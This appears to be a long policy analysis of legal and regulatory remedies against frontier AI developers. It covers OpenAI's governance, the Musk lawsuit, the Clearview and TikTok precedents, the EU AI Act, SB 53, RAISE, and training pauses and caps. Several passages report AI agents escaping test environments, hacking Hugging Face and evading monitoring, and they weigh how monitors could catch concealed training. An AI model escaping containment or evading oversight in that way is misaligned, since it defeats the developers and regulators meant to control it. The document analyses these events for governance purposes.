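| Notice | The nonprofit tells California 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a headquarters outside the state; Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes | Conduct |
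| Reporting | Senior staff meet California officials every quarter, and the company publishes a yearly report on its mission | Conduct |

The safety committee has far more power than Facebook's privacy committee, which could not veto anything. The rule on safety decisions is a conduct duty, but OpenAI had to write it into the company's charter, so it changes what directors may lawfully consider. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose. If an OpenAI director votes to delay a dangerous model and shareholders complain, the director can reply that the charter forbids considering their returns.

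The nonprofit has less control in practice than it does on paper. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 / 74) must be voted in favor for it to pass. Such a removal is therefore unlikely for now, but it will become more likely if the nonprofit sells shares or new investors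 dilute its stake.

The coalition also worries about the nonprofit's financial interest. The nonprofit can halt a release, but it will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it would gain from letting the company move quickly.

The notice requirement gives California three weeks to go to court, but no veto. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and the agreement sets no fine for a breach. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of stock, which its board can give up. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) urged the SEC to pause OpenAI's planned share listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses its governance risks.

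### The committee's first year

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's 2026 testimony that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 software agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

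Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Its power to halt releases could not have prevented the damage, which the models did before release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but part-time directors can't use that authority unless someone tells them what is happening in the laboratory. The coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. By September 2026, OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by 28 October.

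The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, and the committee may have been active despite the lack of public evidence. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the contract that defines the committee's powers and a list of each time the committee has used them.

### Musk's attempt to reverse the restructuring

Elon Musk wanted a court to go much further than the states had. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. When he sued in 2024, he owned a competitor, xAI.

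*The Trial of the Century* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk sought $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and up to $25.1 billion from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. OpenAI's part would have come from the nonprofit, which Musk accused others of robbing, and gone to Musk himself. Even $65.5 billion was about half the value of the nonprofit's stake.

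He changed course three weeks before the trial. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any money for himself and asked for five orders:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments, with the court able to review future products and fundraising;
- the removal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from their jobs;
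- the return to the charity of the two men's shares and other personal gains;
- the return of everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI (2026) replied that a former donor could not sue on the charity's behalf and that California law lets only directors, members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. It argued that the injunction would make a judge police its business decisions indefinitely and displace the two attorneys general. It also said that reversing the deal after six months would upset the plans of everyone who had relied on it.

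The objection to the injunction is persuasive. A judge could not tell which releases break a promise of "safety-first AI development", and would have less technical help than the states can hire. The argument about delay is weaker. Musk cited a case against the door manufacturer JELD-WEN, in which an appeals court upheld an order unwinding a merger even though the private suit began four years after the merger closed. But the court in that case could order the sale of an identifiable factory. To restore the old OpenAI, a judge would have had to decide what to do about investors who had bought shares in the new one.

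No court ruled on any of the five orders. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered questions only about the time limit, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

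Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. It is unlikely to succeed because the timing of his claims was a question of fact, and the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's answer that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). If he wins, he will probably need another trial before a judge considers the remedies.

The case also shows a risk in letting competitors ask for structural remedies. Even without a payment, xAI would have gained if a court had removed OpenAI's leaders and cut off its investors. An attorney general has no such interest, but can settle for less than the public would want.

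### Clearview's victims become part-owners

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and built a tool that lets police search them by face. People whose photos it had copied began suing in 2020, many under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects face data. That law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If 100,000 people had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $100 million, which it could not have paid.

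Clearview and the class settled for a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at a valuation of $225 million. The class gets paid if Clearview sells shares to the public, finds a buyer or liquidates. If none of these happens, a court-appointed settlement master has until as late as September 2027 to claim 17% of the revenue Clearview has earned since the settlement's approval. The settlement master can also sell the class's rights to someone else instead.

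A cash award would probably have bankrupted Clearview, while a 23% stake lets the class collect from money the company hasn't earned yet. Losing that stake hurts the existing owners about as much as a fine of the same value.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement. They argued that the payment was uncertain, that the settlement did not restrict what Clearview does, and that the class would profit only if Clearview, the business that had wronged it, did well. Under the revenue option, for instance, each additional $1 million in face searches Clearview sold would bring the class another $170,000.

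Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, mainly because Clearview could not afford a comparable cash settlement and a trial might have left the class with a judgment against an insolvent company.

Avoiding bankruptcy is a good reason to accept shares as payment, but the objection about incentives remains. The class received an economic interest in Clearview without any real control over it, so the company had the same reasons to collect faces as before. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred Clearview from selling its database to most private businesses, but police remained its main market. The class could have asked for a veto over new uses of the photos, or for a duty to delete anyone's face on request. A fixed debt paid over several years would also have avoided bankruptcy, and the victims' payment would have depended less on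 Clearview's growth.

### TikTok: from supervision to a sale

The US government made TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sell to prevent possible harm, and did not need a court to find that TikTok had broken the law. Officials feared that China could force ByteDance to hand over data on about 170 million American users or to change the algorithm that picks which videos each person sees. They offered no public proof that China had done either in the United States. The fear about data became more credible in 2022, when ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained American journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks.

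TikTok first offered a behavioral remedy. Under a draft agreement from August 2022, a separate US subsidiary would manage Americans' data, and its directors would need government approval. Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's code, and the government could shut the app down in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok said it spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

The government concluded that it could not enforce the agreement. TikTok's code had about two billion lines, and the Justice Department told a court that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. ByteDance's engineers would have kept changing the code during that time. Some data would still have gone to China, and officials did not trust ByteDance to report its own violations. Oracle could have caught a crude breach, such as a bulk transfer of user records, but a slight change in how often the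 algorithm showed videos about Taiwan would have been much harder to detect.

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* two days before the deadline. The Court relied on the risk to users' data rather than the fear of manipulated videos, and held that the government could act on a reasonable prediction without waiting for harm. It also deferred to the government's judgment that the draft agreement was not enough.

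TikTok shut down for less than a day. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and the sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late.

| Owner of the US joint venture | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, 15% each | 45% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's share of the joint venture is just below the 20% at which the law treats a company as under foreign control. The venture has a majority-American board and decides which content to remove.

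Control of the recommendation algorithm is divided. The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data, and Oracle hosts it in the United States. But ByteDance developed the underlying technology and, according to press reports, licenses it to the venture. ByteDance also kept TikTok's US advertising and online shopping businesses. The law forbids the US business from cooperating with its former owner on operating a recommendation algorithm. Whether a licence counts as cooperation probably depends on how much help and how many updates come with it. The government is unlikely to challenge the deal for now, because the president declared that it met the law's conditions and his attorney general is responsible for enforcing them.

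The sale kept much of the supervision that officials had rejected. Oracle still guards the data and reviews the code, but it now owns 15% of the business it checks, a conflict of interest that the 2022 plan did not have. One important improvement on that plan is that the people who run the US app no longer all answer to ByteDance.

### Does a change of control make a company safer?

TikTok is the clearest case for changing ownership, because the feared harm came from its owner being subject to Chinese law. Another owner could hold the same data without being subject to that law. The argument for OpenAI's conditions is less direct. If a conduct rule requires a company to test its models, its directors still want to release them early. Directors who are not allowed to consider profit have less reason to look for a way around the rule.

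Studies of ordinary takeovers suggest that new owners can make a business safer or more dangerous, depending on which is more profitable. Bernstein and Sheen (2016) found that health violations fell at Florida restaurant chains after private equity firms bought them. The improvement was larger in restaurants the chains ran themselves than in franchised ones, where the new owners had less control. But Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that private equity ownership of US nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about 11%.

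One likely explanation is that diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad reputation, but patients and their families find it hard to judge a nursing home's care. An AI developer is more like a nursing home, because outsiders see little of its safety testing. The buyers in these studies wanted profit, so the studies are weaker evidence about a nonprofit with a safety mission. But they give reason to doubt that a court could make a developer safer just by finding it a commercial buyer.

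A nonprofit owner may also be unable to use its powers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had full legal control, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because a planned share sale depended on the company's stability. The states' conditions strengthen the nonprofit's rights but don't change this balance of power. Delaying one model is easier than dismissing a chief executive, though, which may be why Kolter met no resistance.

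Splitting a developer could make matters worse by adding competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of safety concerns, and Anthropic became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Suppose a developer wants to spend three more months testing a model, and each rival independently has a 20% chance of releasing a similar one in that time. The chance that a rival releases first is 20% with one rival and 36% (1 − 0.8²) with two. A fifth rival raises it only from 59% to 67%, so a split does most harm when few companies are at the frontier.

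Even if a court could find a sensible way to divide the developer, a split would also spread safety staff more thinly. If 30 people test a model for dangerous abilities, and each successor company gets a copy of the model and 15 of the testers, each team has to cover the same dangers with half the people. Some testers would probably leave for other companies during the split.

Transferring control of a developer would also leave its dangerous model in use. TikTok's users kept getting recommendations from technology ByteDance had built, and Clearview's settlement left its database running. An authority that transfers control because a model is unsafe therefore needs a separate order for the model. That order could keep the model offline until the new owner has repeated the safety tests and an independent examiner has checked the results. The authority should also give whoever can halt the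 next release their own staff, and make sure their pay doesn't rise when the company moves faster.

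## Frontier developers: what safety laws let a regulator order

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission order developers to keep unsafe models offline. California and New York enforce their safety laws with fines, while US federal agencies must rely on older consumer protection laws.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce systemic risks such as loss of control or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the retraining estimate above, the smaller example model (6 × 10²⁴) is below that threshold and the larger (3 × 10²⁶) is far above it.

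The Commission could not enforce these duties until a year later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity held by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles general-purpose models. The first is to demand documents, and the second is to demand access to the model to run its own tests. The third is to require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls measures under the third power "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Refusing to hand over information is a separate ground for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

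So far the AI Office has mostly talked to developers. The European Commission describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues" before August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model since then. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official says the office has 145 staff, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

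The Act may also not cover the most serious recent incident, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. The models were under evaluation, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could argue that the duty to reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including development, but no court has settled the question.

### California and New York

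California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework (California Legislature, *California Statutes*). Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

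New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, closely follows SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the final law dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

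| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of a duty, refusal of information or access, or defiance of a measure | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of own framework | Broadly the same as SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | European Commission | California attorney general | New York attorney general and Department of Financial Services |
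| Withdrawal of a model | Yes | No | No express power |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Known use | Talks with developers | No known penalty | None yet |

The state fines are tiny for a large developer. One with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

| Annual revenue | One SB 53 violation | Later RAISE violation | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
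| $500 million, the state laws' threshold | 0.2% | 0.6% | Slightly over 3% |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.015% | 3%, or $600 million |
| $200 billion, about Meta's in 2025 | 0.0005% | 0.0015% | 3%, or $6 billion |

By the earlier rule, the $600 million fine would deter a violation worth up to $120 million if the chance of paying it were one in five. Losing access to the market could cost far more. If Europe supplied a fifth of the $20 billion in annual revenue, a ban there would cost the developer $333 million a month, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months.

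### Complaints that OpenAI broke its promises

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its framework for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the company had complied.

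The dispute shows the weakness of fining a company for breaking its own framework, since a company can avoid violations by promising less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires. Breaching the older framework may therefore not violate SB 53.

California sued OpenAI in November, after the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its test environment was flawed, ignored signs that agents had escaped from it, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims OpenAI disclosed only 28 of the incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging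 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count. Even if all 80 incidents were separate violations, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $80 million.

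The older laws let the state ask for more. Under them, a judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice or remove a hazard that threatens the public, and can attach conditions to the order. California could ask for secure test environments, limits on what experimental models can reach, or a halt to certain tests until an outsider has checked the safeguards. The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a similar one on advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

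Nuisance law is less certain to apply. Companies have usually faced nuisance claims over pollution, lead paint or opioids, where the hazard was already in the community. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the environment that failed, though the state can answer that the incidents continued after July.

### What the FTC could add

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony later that month from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. A subpoena does not mean the agency has found a violation.

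If the FTC proved that a developer had misled customers about its safeguards, it could order the company to stop making such claims, run a safety programme and hire an outside assessor. As with Facebook, it could seek a fine only if the company later broke the order. It could also temporarily ban a particular use, as it did with Rite Aid. Deleting the model would be harder to justify, because the agency has mostly ordered deletion for models built from improperly obtained data, and a false claim about monitoring does not mean the training data was improperly obtained.

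On 1 July, the FTC proposed a policy statement about developers who steer a model's answers away from what users reasonably expect. The FTC would treat this as potentially deceptive if developers don't tell users, even if a state law requires the change, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). The proposal follows a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

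SB 53 and RAISE mostly require documents and reports, so the statement would barely conflict with them. It could matter more to a remedy. If a California judge ordered OpenAI to make its models refuse certain hacking requests, the company would be changing the models' answers to satisfy state law. A clear notice to users should solve most of the problem, since the FTC objects to undisclosed changes.

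### What OpenAI's pauses show a monitor

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it has since added.

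Developers can stop a training run without losing it because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other settings needed to continue. The main burden of stopping is lost time and idle chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, or about $53 million for an eleven-day pause, less whatever the developer earns by using the chips for something else. OpenAI's experience would weaken a developer's claim in court that it couldn't halt training without destroying its work.

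Halting a run quickly is harder. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now says that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and that output also stops if that system becomes unavailable.

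But somebody first has to notice the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff must then pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and according to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of it from the victim.

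A monitor enforcing a compulsory pause would need at least:

- a list of every training and evaluation job, including small ones that the order allows;
- records of chip and electricity use, to find jobs missing from the list;
- digital fingerprints of the saved weights at the start and end of the pause, to check that the developer resumed from the same point;
- all alerts, including those that staff dismissed, as OpenAI's staff did with the warning in June;
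- the power to test the halt system without notice.

The chip records are meant to detect training that the fingerprints would miss, because a developer could leave the saved copy untouched and train another one elsewhere.

In November OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A court appointing a monitor could use much of this design, but it would have to choose the assessors itself and stop the company from ending their access.

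The pauses were voluntary, so they offer limited evidence about how an ordered pause would work. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI decided for itself when it had met that condition. A company ordered to stop while its rivals catch up has a strong reason to keep a run going in secret, whereas a company that chose to stop has little reason to do so.

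OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests a better test for restarting, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear companies produce, though OpenAI accepts that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI. A regulator could bar a violator from resuming until an independent reviewer accepts its documentation.

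### Capping what a developer may build

A capability cap would let a violator keep its existing models but not train stronger ones until it had fixed its safety problems, much as the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing. No authority has imposed one on an AI developer. The closest proposals are for voluntary limits that would apply to every leading company.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The measure they had in mind came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued for perplexity a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability pᵢ at each of n steps, then

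loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if choosing between two equally likely options. On OpenAI's private code, loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, lowering perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to cross a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone.

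Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and that a developer can change it by altering the training mix or the format of the test. He also warned that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. His comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's capability index supports the first objection.

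| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a cap would still allow. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he estimates that among publicly downloadable models, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If this also held for frontier developers, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply so directly to them, especially if companies under a cap put all their effort into the other stages.

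Kaplan's objections apply more strongly to a penalty than to a voluntary agreement. Companies that agreed to slow down might cooperate on a fair test, but a company under a penalty would look for ways around it. For example, it could keep code out of pretraining to worsen its score and add the code back later. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a regulator could not compare developers' scores.

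A cap on computing power would be easier to check, since chips, electricity and cloud contracts leave records outside the developer's control. But the cap would loosen as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, then after three years a developer could stay under the cap and build a model that would have needed up to eight times the cap when it was set. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

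The better penalty is probably a cap on the total computation the violator can use for training, including reinforcement learning. The regulator would review the cap every few months, using capability tests run by outsiders. The cap would still help the violator's competitors, and it could make the public less safe if one of them was less careful.

### Bans, licences and kill switches

The harshest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would apply to every developer, whether or not it had broken a rule. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

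The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the list of precursors is broad enough to cover existing systems. If so, the ban would eliminate many of the benefits of lawful AI, and courts would have to decide which products had crossed the line. Another objection is that a US ban would not bind developers abroad. Supporters can answer that it makes no sense to wait for a violation if the first serious one might cause irreversible harm. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That would spare most current products, but regulators would need to distinguish clearly between recursive self-improvement and the ordinary use of AI to write code.

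Licensing would be a milder step. California could suspend Cruise's permit, but neither the AI Act nor the two state laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, so regulators have no permit to suspend. Requiring a licence would let a regulator stop a risky training run before it caused harm, though a slow or cautious regulator could also delay safe ones.

Soares reports that some US lawmakers want developers to build in a kill switch. OpenAI's failure in September suggests that a law requiring one should also require regular tests of the switch.

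### Why a recall can come too late

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Recall is simple for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

Downloaded copies of a model, like those of Meta's Llama models, keep working whatever the developer does. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% delete it when a regulator asks, 1,000 copies remain, and any one of their owners can upload it again. Regulators can make the model harder to get by pressing hosting sites to remove the files. They can also make a very large model harder to run by pressing cloud companies, because it needs expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least thirteen 80-gigabyte chips just to hold it. That would stop most individuals, but not a well-funded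 criminal group or a government with its own data centre.

Theft is worse, because the regulator may not know who has the model, and a thief will not obey an order. The thief can train the model further to remove its refusals. Recalling the developer's version would take the model away from lawful customers while the stolen copy stayed in use. The most important order for a dangerous model therefore comes before release and requires the developer to secure the weights and not publish them until outsiders have tested the model.
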